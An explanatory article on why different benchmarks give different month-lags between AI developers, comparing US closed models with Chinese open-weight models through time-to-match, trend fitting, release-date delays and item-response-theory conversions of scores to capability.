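# Why different benchmarks give different lags between the same AI developers

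## What a lag in months means and how it is read from one benchmark

The lag between two AI developers is the number of months by which one developer's models trail the other's at a given level of performance. Analysts use it to compare companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. For example, they compare OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States with DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China. If a company releases a model in September that only matches the score of a model its rival released in January, the company is eight months behind on that test. The same two companies may be a month apart on a different test.

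Governments follow these figures partly because a lag gives time to prepare. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the lag between open-weight and closed models as time for defenders to act. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. A closed model is available only through an interface its developer controls. While open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders who have the best closed models can repair their systems before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

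### Scores and the tasks behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and a score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Benchmarks vary widely in what a model has to do to earn a mark. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs a broad set of benchmarks and describes each one in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of an open-weight Chinese model.

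GPQA Diamond, a common knowledge benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics written by PhD-level specialists. It includes only questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The model reads a question, reasons for as long as its settings allow, and picks an option.

In mathematics the model also gives a single answer, but it must complete a derivation without error to reach it. CAISI's OTIS-AIME test has 30 competition problems at advanced high-school level. Every answer is a whole number below 1,000, so marking is easy.

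Coding benchmarks grade a model by running the code it writes. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 real problems from 12 public software projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a bug, edits the code, and is scored on how many of the relevant tests then pass. In PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, the model rewrites a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases measure how much of the new version works.

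Both of those coding tests are also agentic, meaning that the model works through many steps with tools instead of just answering a question. It opens files, runs commands, reads the error messages and tries again. Software called a scaffold passes its commands to the computer and returns the results. Agentic tests can also have goals other than writing software. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The score is the number of steps completed, averaged over ten runs. A model that stalls at step 11 gets no credit for anything it could have done at step 12, and AISI notes that one can't tell from the record of a run whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

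A lag in months is appealing largely because it gives a common unit to gaps that otherwise have none, such as ten percentage points on GPQA Diamond and five steps through a network. It measures each gap against the leader's own release history, which looks different on every benchmark.

### Time-to-match

The frontier is the best performance any model in a stated group has reached by a given date. The group may be one company's models, one country's models, or all closed models. A frontier never falls, because a weaker later release does not change the best earlier result.

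Time-to-match is the lag that results from taking the follower's score and looking up when the leader first reached it. Write *s* for the follower's score, t_F for the date on which the follower released the model that earned it, and t_L(*s*) for the earliest date on which the leader had a model scoring at least *s*. Then

lag = t_F − t_L(*s*).

yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this calculation to open-weight and proprietary models. For example, it pairs Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and gives a lag of 3.4 months, though the scores come from a composite index (a single score computed from several benchmarks).

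One pair of developers can have two lags. In an invented example, the leader releases four models in a year and the follower releases one.

| Model | Release date | Science questions | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1 | 1 January | 80% | 40% |
| Leader 2 | 1 April | 85% | 52% |
| Leader 3 | 1 June | 89% | 63% |
| Leader 4 | 1 August | 91% | 75% |
| Follower | 1 September | 91% | 40% |

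The follower scores 91% on science questions, a score the leader first reached on 1 August, so the lag is one month. The follower scores 40% on software repair, which the leader reached on 1 January, so the lag on that test is eight months. Both lags are correct and describe the same two models. Their average, four and a half months, is not the lag on either test.

The method also can't always give an exact lag. If the follower had scored 35% on software repair, below every score in the table, an analyst could conclude only that the lag exceeds eight months. If it had scored 93% on science questions, it would have been ahead, and there would be no lag to compute.

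### Looking back and looking forward

Both lags in the example are backward-looking, meaning that they measure the time since the leader reached the follower's present performance. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present performance. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) distinguishes the two and notes that a forward-looking lag is a forecast, subject to uncertainty about computing power, talent and the pace of research.

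In the example, the follower has to climb from 40% to 75% on software repair to match the model that the leader released on 1 August. The leader's scores rose by about five points a month. If the follower keeps that pace, it reaches 75% on 1 April of the next year, eight months after the leader, and the two lags agree. If it gains only three and a half points a month from the same 40%, it reaches 75% on 1 July, and the forward-looking lag is eleven months.

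Backward- and forward-looking lags differ in the same way in real data. In July 2026, scaling01 put the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, about six months behind the US frontier, a backward-looking lag based on fitted trends in a composite index. On the same trends, Chinese models would not reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, until March 2027, a forward-looking lag of eleven months. The six-month figure is backward-looking, so it does not mean that China will match today's best American model in six months.

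Even a good forecast of this kind assumes that both sides carry on as they are. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object that the present lag does not settle how large the gap would be if US companies deliberately slowed down. They argue that Chinese models owe part of their capability to the United States, through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and that this part depends on what the leader does.

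### When the scores fall between releases

In the invented table, the follower's scores exactly match earlier scores by the leader, but real scores usually do not. Suppose the follower had scored 46% on software repair, between the leader's January model at 40% and its April model at 52%. One solution is to report that the follower is at least five months behind, counting from the April model, and at most eight, counting from the January model. Interpolating between the two scores gives six and a half months.

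The other solution is to fit a trend line to each side's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. CAISI fits such lines for the United States and China by least squares, using every model that was more capable than all earlier ones from its country, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. scaling01 also prefers trend lines, because they favour neither neighbouring model and show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. However, the measured lag depends on the shape of curve the analyst chooses, and a line through past releases smooths over a sudden jump.

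On the composite index, Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives a bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months for its lag. The trend lines gave 6.1 months, which is outside that bracket. scaling01 concedes that the lines may overstate Kimi K3's lag if the model marks a real break in the Chinese trend, which only later releases can show. The bracket is the safer estimate of where one model stands on its release day because it rests on fewer assumptions.

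Analysts also differ over when to stop counting. Time-to-match stays fixed once the follower has released its model, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recalculates the lag for every day. It takes the best Chinese model available and counts back to the last day on which the leading US model was no better, so the lag grows daily while the follower releases nothing. This rule also treats ties differently. In the table, the leader was no better than 40% on software repair until its April release, so on 1 September the follower would be five months behind by Epoch AI's rule and eight by time-to-match.

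Some analysts measure the lag at fixed score levels instead of at the follower's score, as *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* does with one programming benchmark. The result then depends on the level chosen. In the table, a threshold of 40% on software repair gives a lag of eight months, but the lag at 50% cannot be measured yet because the follower has not reached that score. Noise in the scores also affects the lag. CAISI reports a standard error of two points for GLM-5.2's 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, and in the invented science column, a two-point change in score moves the lag between one month and three.

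### Groups and pairs of developers

Most published lags are between groups of models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. An October 2026 note listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page makes the same comparison and puts open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking ability. The two groupings largely overlap, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading US models are closed.

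Measuring lags between groups of developers suits policy questions, which tend to concern countries or the models anyone can download, and seldom how one company compares with another. A group also releases more models than a single company does, so the lag can be measured more finely.

Different companies in a group hold the lead at different times. A group reaches a score on the earliest date any member reaches it, so a follower's lag behind the group equals its largest lag behind any single member. If a second US company in the example reached 40% on software repair on 1 March, the follower is six months behind that company but still eight months behind "the United States". The best Chinese model likewise determines China's lag, so a Chinese company with a weaker model is further behind than the headline number.

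A lead measured for a group of developers may not hold for every member. On the composite index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found that the US frontier was ahead of the Chinese one in July 2026, but Google's trend line was already behind the Chinese models.

The lag between two models sometimes matches the lag between two frontiers. CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and that the US frontier led the Chinese one by roughly eight months. It is unsurprising that the two figures are close, since V4 Pro was the strongest Chinese model CAISI had tested.

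The method can also compare two companies directly. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* plots how many months ahead of Anthropic each of OpenAI's best models was, with negative values for models that were behind. Comparing close rivals requires negative values because either one can be ahead at different times.

### Release dates and internal dates

All these calculations use release dates, because outsiders seldom know when a developer first had a working model of that quality. The two dates can be months apart. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the safety group Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished the main phase of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten. Buck thinks competition has since pushed companies to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Even so, Anthropic's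 staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. scaling01 still used the announcement date, reasoning that outsiders don't know the matching internal dates for the other models.

A lag measured from release dates is off by the difference between the two developers' delays in releasing finished models. If the leader holds each model back for three months and the follower for one, release dates understate the lag by two months. scaling01 suspects that release dates also understate the lag of Chinese companies behind US ones, because the US companies test more thoroughly for safety before release, and guesses that the error is about a month. Release dates also miss models that a company never releases. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public scores, and warns that this may make its estimate of the lag between open-weight and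 closed models too small.

This kind of error shifts the lag on every benchmark by the same amount, as long as each developer's delay is steady. With the delays just described, the hypothetical follower would be three months behind on science questions and ten months behind on software repair, so the two lags would still differ by seven months.

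## How far the estimates diverge for the same models

Real models can show a spread nearly as wide as the seven months in that example. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model it placed about eight months behind the US frontier, is useful because CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance and ran them itself. The table below compares V4 Pro (released 24 April 2026) with two closed US models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (23 April). It also includes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (16 June), which CAISI assessed by early July.

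| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 98% | 94% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 75% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
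| PortBench | Software | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

SMT and PUMaC are school mathematics contests like OTIS-AIME, and FrontierScience includes problems from international science olympiads. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver must infer from a few examples.

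V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, so its lag behind Anthropic on those tests was less than the 2.6 months between the two releases. Their GPQA Diamond scores were one point apart, which is within the standard error. But V4 Pro was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the cyber test, so its lag there was longer than 2.6 months, and perhaps much longer. CAISI's table can't give an exact figure because it includes no older flagship model. The cyber score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a subset of the challenges.

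CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 overall, but its older scores for GPT-5 suggest that the lag varies across benchmarks. In December 2025, CAISI published GPT-5's scores on four of the benchmarks it later used to test V4 Pro: 87% on GPQA, 92% on both SMT and OTIS-AIME, and 63% on SWE-Bench Verified. V4 Pro beat all four. If the two models are level overall, V4 Pro was presumably weaker than GPT-5 on some of the other tests, and its lag on those would be longer than eight months. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations.

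ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench are also private benchmarks, whose makers keep the questions secret so that developers cannot easily train on them. *How far behind are open models?*, which collects lags from 17 benchmarks, found a similar contrast, with open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private benchmarks and four to six months behind on public ones.

V4 Pro's 46% on ARC-AGI-2 cannot be reliably converted into months by looking up when a closed model first scored that much in other published results. CAISI ran the models in a different setting from those results, as a comment on *How far behind are open models* points out, and it averages the scores differently from the benchmark's official method.

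### GLM-5.2 overall and in cyber

GLM-5.2 scored within three points of V4 Pro on every benchmark they share except the cyber test, where it was seven points ahead. CAISI judged its overall capability similar to GPT-5.2's, which OpenAI released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. In cyber, CAISI matched it with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its cyber lag is therefore shorter than its overall lag, the opposite of what we would expect if followers always did worst on agentic tests.

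The cyber match is itself a pooled estimate from several tests. On CTF-Archive-Diamond alone, GLM-5.2 was still seven points below Opus 4.6.

The lag in software depends on the test. Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, so that description implies a lag of two months at most. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was 18 points behind Opus 4.6, which puts the lag above four months.

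GLM-5.2's results differ most between benchmarks when it is compared with Mythos Preview, the strongest US model in CAISI's July table. GLM-5.2 scored higher on the SMT contest, 98% against 95%, although the difference is within the margin of error. On ExploitBench it scored 21% against 57%. For each of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities, a model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model has to build the most powerful exploit it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running code of its own choosing.

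### Short hacking tasks and long attacks

AISI tested the same two Chinese models in July 2026 and found different lags even within cybersecurity. It used 70 short tasks, each requiring a specific skill such as reverse engineering, cryptography or finding a flaw in a website. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest eight require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

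On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then ran a larger set of 96 tasks with 20 times the allowance of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The matches did not change, which suggests they did not depend on a tight allowance.

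AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network gave longer lags. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, so on average it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before V4 Pro and was already behind the cyber frontier at the time. V4 Pro's lag on this attack must therefore be more than seven months, and AISI's headline range of four to seven months for the two models slightly understates it.

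AISI treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Results on its other networks were broadly consistent with the long-attack result. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so it thinks its tests slightly underestimate them.

The next table adds the lags that yaroslavvb calculated from the Artificial Analysis index. The closed model with comparable performance is in brackets.

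| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | 5 months (Opus 4.5) | 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| Cyber tests combined (CAISI) | – | 4 months (Opus 4.6) |
| All fields combined (CAISI) | 8 months (GPT-5) | 6 months (GPT-5.2) |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | more than 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) | nearly 7 months (Opus 4.5) |

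V4 Pro's longest lag is almost four times its shortest, and GLM-5.2's is about twice its shortest. Each column compares one Chinese open-weight model with closed US models, so the Chinese model's release date is the same throughout the column. Differences in grouping or release delays cannot explain the spread. V4 Pro's widest disagreement is between two overall measures, the Artificial Analysis index and CAISI's combined estimate, so uneven ability across fields cannot fully explain it either. DeepSeek's own results also put the model about two months behind.

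### GLM-5.3 and newer cyber results

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. By its own figures, Z.ai had no lag behind Anthropic on one hacking test but was well behind on another. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can detect vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, where the model has to build the exploit, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

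Even GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score was a big advance. CAISI had measured 21% for GLM-5.2 and later measured 32% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Z.ai's score for GLM-5.3 nearly matched the 57% that CAISI recorded for Mythos Preview, a model announced four months earlier, but the two scores may not be comparable because CAISI used its own implementation of the benchmark.

Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, they write that both models have strong capabilities for building complete exploits without human help. This is a comparison of what the models can do, and they may still differ in how often they succeed.

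Epoch AI's estimate of the cyber lag is longer, at six to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's article of October 2026, bases the estimate on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite index, that uses cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that version. Some of the difference from the four-month figure may come from how the lag is counted. Under Epoch AI's usual rule, the lag keeps growing after the follower's release. If Barry counted back from October, the lag would start in March or April, close to the announcement of Mythos Preview, and the two estimates could refer to much the same level of ability.

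GLM-5.3 completed only three of 13 long, multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Converting this result into a lag in months would require the dates on which closed models completed the same number of scenarios.

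### Epoch AI's lags by field

Epoch AI's estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary by field. On its general capabilities index, the ECI, the average lag was four months between January and May 2026. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. In October, the lag in cyber was six to seven months.

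These figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in spatial reasoning and hacking than they are in general. They are weaker evidence than the results for V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 because they do not track the same model across tests. The best open-weight model changed between May and October, and the best closed models also improved.

The general figure also depends on a lenient definition of a match. Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty in each index score by recalculating the index many times from resampled data. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open-weight model's best estimate must be higher instead, the general lag rises from four months to six, which is almost the same as the cyber lag.

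The top score on the furniture test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, or about five points a month. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 points. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, all the models in CAISI's July table score within about five points of each other.

### Long software tasks

Followers have often trailed by more on long programming tasks than on examination questions. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR hires skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer.

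In June 2025 METR found that DeepSeek's models were about as capable as the frontier models of late 2024. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released on 28 May 2025, had a time horizon of 31 minutes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 29 minutes in October 2024 and OpenAI's o1 had reached 39 minutes that December, so R1-0528 lagged by between 5.7 and 7.2 months.

METR's data give a second, longer lag for R1-0528 on the same tasks when the model has to succeed more reliably. The task length at which R1-0528 succeeded 80% of the time was just under four minutes. That result falls between those of the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, so the lag is 8.5 to 11.2 months.

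Both figures are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for the 31-minute horizon is 13 to 64 minutes. METR also spent only about one working day trying to get the best performance from each DeepSeek model, less than it had spent on some earlier models.

R1-0528 did much better on questions with short answers. In scores CAISI published in December 2025, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released six days earlier, on GPQA (81% against 79%), SMT (88% against 82%) and OTIS-AIME (73% against 67%). R1-0528 therefore had no lag behind Anthropic on those tests, but on SWE-Bench Verified it scored 45% against Opus 4's 67%. This difference between results on exam questions and on agentic software work already existed in a model released 11 months before V4 Pro.

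METR's later measurements include few follower models. The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs to May 2026, and the last Chinese model in it is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, added in November 2025. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The lag of a follower below that limit can still be calculated by looking back to the date when a US model reached the same level.

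On another programming benchmark, the lag in 2025 was even longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models had not caught up with o1's advance after 11 months. By comparison, the average lag on Epoch AI's general index was three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

Followers are not always far behind on long software tasks. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult software engineering projects, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 was fifth. A rank does not give a lag in months, and it depends on which models the benchmark's operators have tested.

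### Mathematics

The common claim that followers are level with leaders in mathematics describes a few school contests at a particular time. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on SMT (93% against 92%) but well below it on OTIS-AIME (84% against 92%). Moonshot AI therefore had no measurable lag behind OpenAI on SMT, but on OTIS-AIME it had not yet matched a model OpenAI had released three months earlier.

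By mid-2026 V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored 96% or more on the two contests, and the difference had disappeared. But followers have trailed by many months on FrontierMath, a harder set of largely unpublished problems that go up to research level.

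## Why equal scores can hide unequal capability

Once followers and leaders all score 96% or more on a school mathematics contest, a better model has almost no room to score higher, though it still has plenty on FrontierMath. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a wide score gap on one test and almost none on another, so some of the difference in lags comes from the tests themselves.

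### The curve from capability to score

Educational testers have long had to compare students who took different examinations. Their method, item response theory, uses a curve to relate a test-taker's capability to the expected score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the standard logistic form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a capability number, and each benchmark has a slope and a difficulty number on the same scale as capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope sets how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes the difficulty level. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn the result into a share between 0 and 1. The curve is S-shaped. It is steepest at 50% and almost flat for models far too weak or far too strong for the benchmark.

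WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data sets, and ARC-AGI is the predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzle test. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale of Epoch AI's index, the ECI, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Because the slopes differ, the same ten-point difference in capability produces a gap of 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI.

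In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) relate scores to capability with an S-shaped curve because they assumed that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability unless a test is much too easy or much too hard. They also assumed that the transitions between these ranges are smooth. They interpret the slope as a measure of how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The curve is steep if all the tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of them, and shallow if the test mixes easy and hard tasks.

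### From points to months

The logistic curve has a convenient property. At a score *s*, written as a fraction, its steepness is slope × *s* × (1 − *s*). This is how much the score rises for each extra point of capability. If the leader's capability rises by *g* points a month, its score rises each month by that steepness times *g*. Dividing the gap between two scores by the leader's monthly gain gives the lag:

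lag ≈ score gap / [slope × *s* × (1 − *s*) × *g*]

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This makes *g* about 1.17 points a month. At a score of 50% on WeirdML, the leader gains 0.08 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1.17 = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points a month, so one percentage point corresponds to about 0.4 months. The next table repeats the calculation at higher scores.

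| Score | One percentage point on WeirdML | One percentage point on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 months | 0.2 months |
| 80% | 0.7 months | 0.3 months |
| 90% | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 95% | 2.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 98% | 5.5 months | 2.1 months |

A one-point gap at 95% represents about five times as many months of lag as a one-point gap at 50%, whatever the benchmark's slope. The slope matters as much as the score. At 50%, a ten-point gap represents a lag of about four months on WeirdML and less than two on ARC-AGI.

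The formula works only for small gaps, because the curve's steepness changes. For larger gaps, converting each score to log-odds, ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)), and dividing the difference by the slope gives the exact gap. If a leader scores 98% on WeirdML and a follower scores 90%, the exact gap is 21 ECI points, or 18 months. The small-gap formula gives nine and a half months if *s* is the follower's score.

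Small measurement errors can also hide a lag of many months near the top of the scale. Suppose two models both score 95% on a test with WeirdML's slope, but one result is two points too high and the other is two points too low. The true scores are 93% and 97%, which are more than nine months apart. Around 50%, the same errors would hide a lag of less than two months.

Near-equal scores on a saturated test are weak evidence that the lag is short, because a follower that has caught up and one that is most of a year behind can get almost the same result. For the same reason, they are not evidence that the lag is long. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on school mathematics contests, all 96% or 97%, are consistent with either case, and a harder test would be needed to tell which is true.

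Ho and colleagues note that wrong questions or answers can make scores level off below 100%, so a test saturates earlier. If such mistakes cap scores at 97% on a test with WeirdML's slope, a model that scores 95% is much closer to the top than it appears, and one percentage point at that level corresponds to 5.5 months instead of 2.3. Guessing has a similar effect at the bottom of the scale. Random answers score 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, so scores just above that level are weak evidence of capability.

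### Which tests separate which models

A benchmark measures capability precisely only over a limited range. Its precision depends on how much scores vary by chance and how steeply the curve of score against capability rises at the model's level. Dividing the error in the score by that steepness gives the error in capability. If the error in the score is the same at every level, the error in capability is about five times larger at a score of 95% than at 50%.

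That probably overstates the loss, since scores tend to vary less near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI models the variation as proportional to the square root of *s* × (1 − *s*). On that assumption, the error in capability at 95% is only 2.3 times the error at 50%.

Three mathematics tests of increasing difficulty illustrate the ranges: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. The scores below come from Epoch AI, and the index values come from an early version of the ECI.

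| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98 | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini | 137 | – | 47% | 1% |
| o4-mini | 144 | – | 82% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K easily separates the two Llama models, but it was nearly saturated by the time of GPT-4. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91% on it, one point below GPT-4, although its ECI was six points lower. OTIS Mock AIME was the most informative of the three for models with an ECI between about 130 and 145. On that test, o1-mini scored 40 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while both models scored 1% on FrontierMath. FrontierMath alone would have shown no lag between those two because it was too hard for both, just as GSM8K was too easy to show the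 gap between Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and GPT-4.

A benchmark designer has to trade precision against range. A test with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty can detect small differences between models near that level, but it is useless for comparing much weaker models with each other, or much stronger ones. If the 1,000 questions range from easy to very hard, the test works for a wider range of models but has fewer questions at each level, so the results there are noisier.

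WeirdML and ARC-AGI show the same trade-off. On the curves above, a given gain in capability raises the ARC-AGI score more than the WeirdML score only for models with an ECI between about 134 and 157. Frontier models are now above that range. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an ECI of 166. At that level, the expected score is 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, so one percentage point corresponds to 0.8 months on WeirdML and more than three months on ARC-AGI. WeirdML is therefore now better for comparing frontier models, although ARC-AGI, with its steeper curve, was better in 2025.

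At the current pace, frontier scores take about 11 months to rise from 20% to 80% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and 30 months on one as shallow as WeirdML. A steep benchmark may therefore measure lags precisely for less than a year.

### How the leader's speed changes the lag

The same gap in capability means a shorter lag when the leader is improving faster. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 ECI points in early 2026. If the frontier rises 14 points a year, that gap is about seven months, close to the six months Epoch AI gets with its stricter definition of a match. Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024, when the same gap would have been a lag of about a year.

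A steady lag in months can also hide a widening gap in points. A follower that stayed six months behind would have trailed by about four ECI points at the earlier pace of progress and by seven at the present one. The gap in points is more useful for judging how much worse the follower's models are, while the lag in months is more useful for predicting how soon an ability will spread.

Some abilities improve much faster than the general index, so a huge gap in scores may reflect a lag of only a few months. Mantell and Stewart give the example of Slay the Spire, a strategy video game. Leading models had trouble winning it, but six months later they won more than nine in ten runs at its base difficulty. A follower that still struggles with the game could therefore be only about six months behind a leader that nearly always wins.

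The pace of progress also varies from month to month, and time-to-match is very sensitive to a slow spell in the leader's history. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out four days apart in April 2026. They scored 151.0 and 149.2 on the ECI, in data that Epoch AI retrieved that September. At the average pace, that difference amounts to a month and a half of progress. However, the US frontier had barely moved between GPT-5, which scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1 in November. GPT-5 was the first US model to reach V4 Pro's score, eight and a half months before V4 Pro came out. Gemini 3 Pro was the first to reach Kimi K2.6's score, five months before Kimi K2.6 came out. The lags therefore differ by three and a half months, although the scores' uncertainty intervals overlap.

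### Lewis's objection

These conversions treat capability as a quantity with equal units, so that the step from 140 to 150 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. Gregory Lewis's *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Temperature in degrees Celsius has it, because each extra degree is the same amount hotter, but examination marks do not. A student who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but is not 50% better, and there is no reason to think each mark represents an equal step in ability.

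To address this, item response theory converts marks into capability, but Lewis argues that the equal units come from the curve itself. With a slope of 1, the logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. A differently shaped curve would give different sizes, and the data may not show which is right. Lewis cites a comparison by Ho and colleagues in which the logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the benchmark scores almost equally well (R² values of 0.864 and 0.868).

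On the straight line, a percentage point converts to the same number of months at 95% as at 50%, until the model reaches 100%. The fivefold difference calculated above therefore comes from the assumed curve, not from measurement. The argument against trusting near-equal scores on saturated tests requires only that scores stop rising at some ceiling while capability continues to rise, which is true on either curve.

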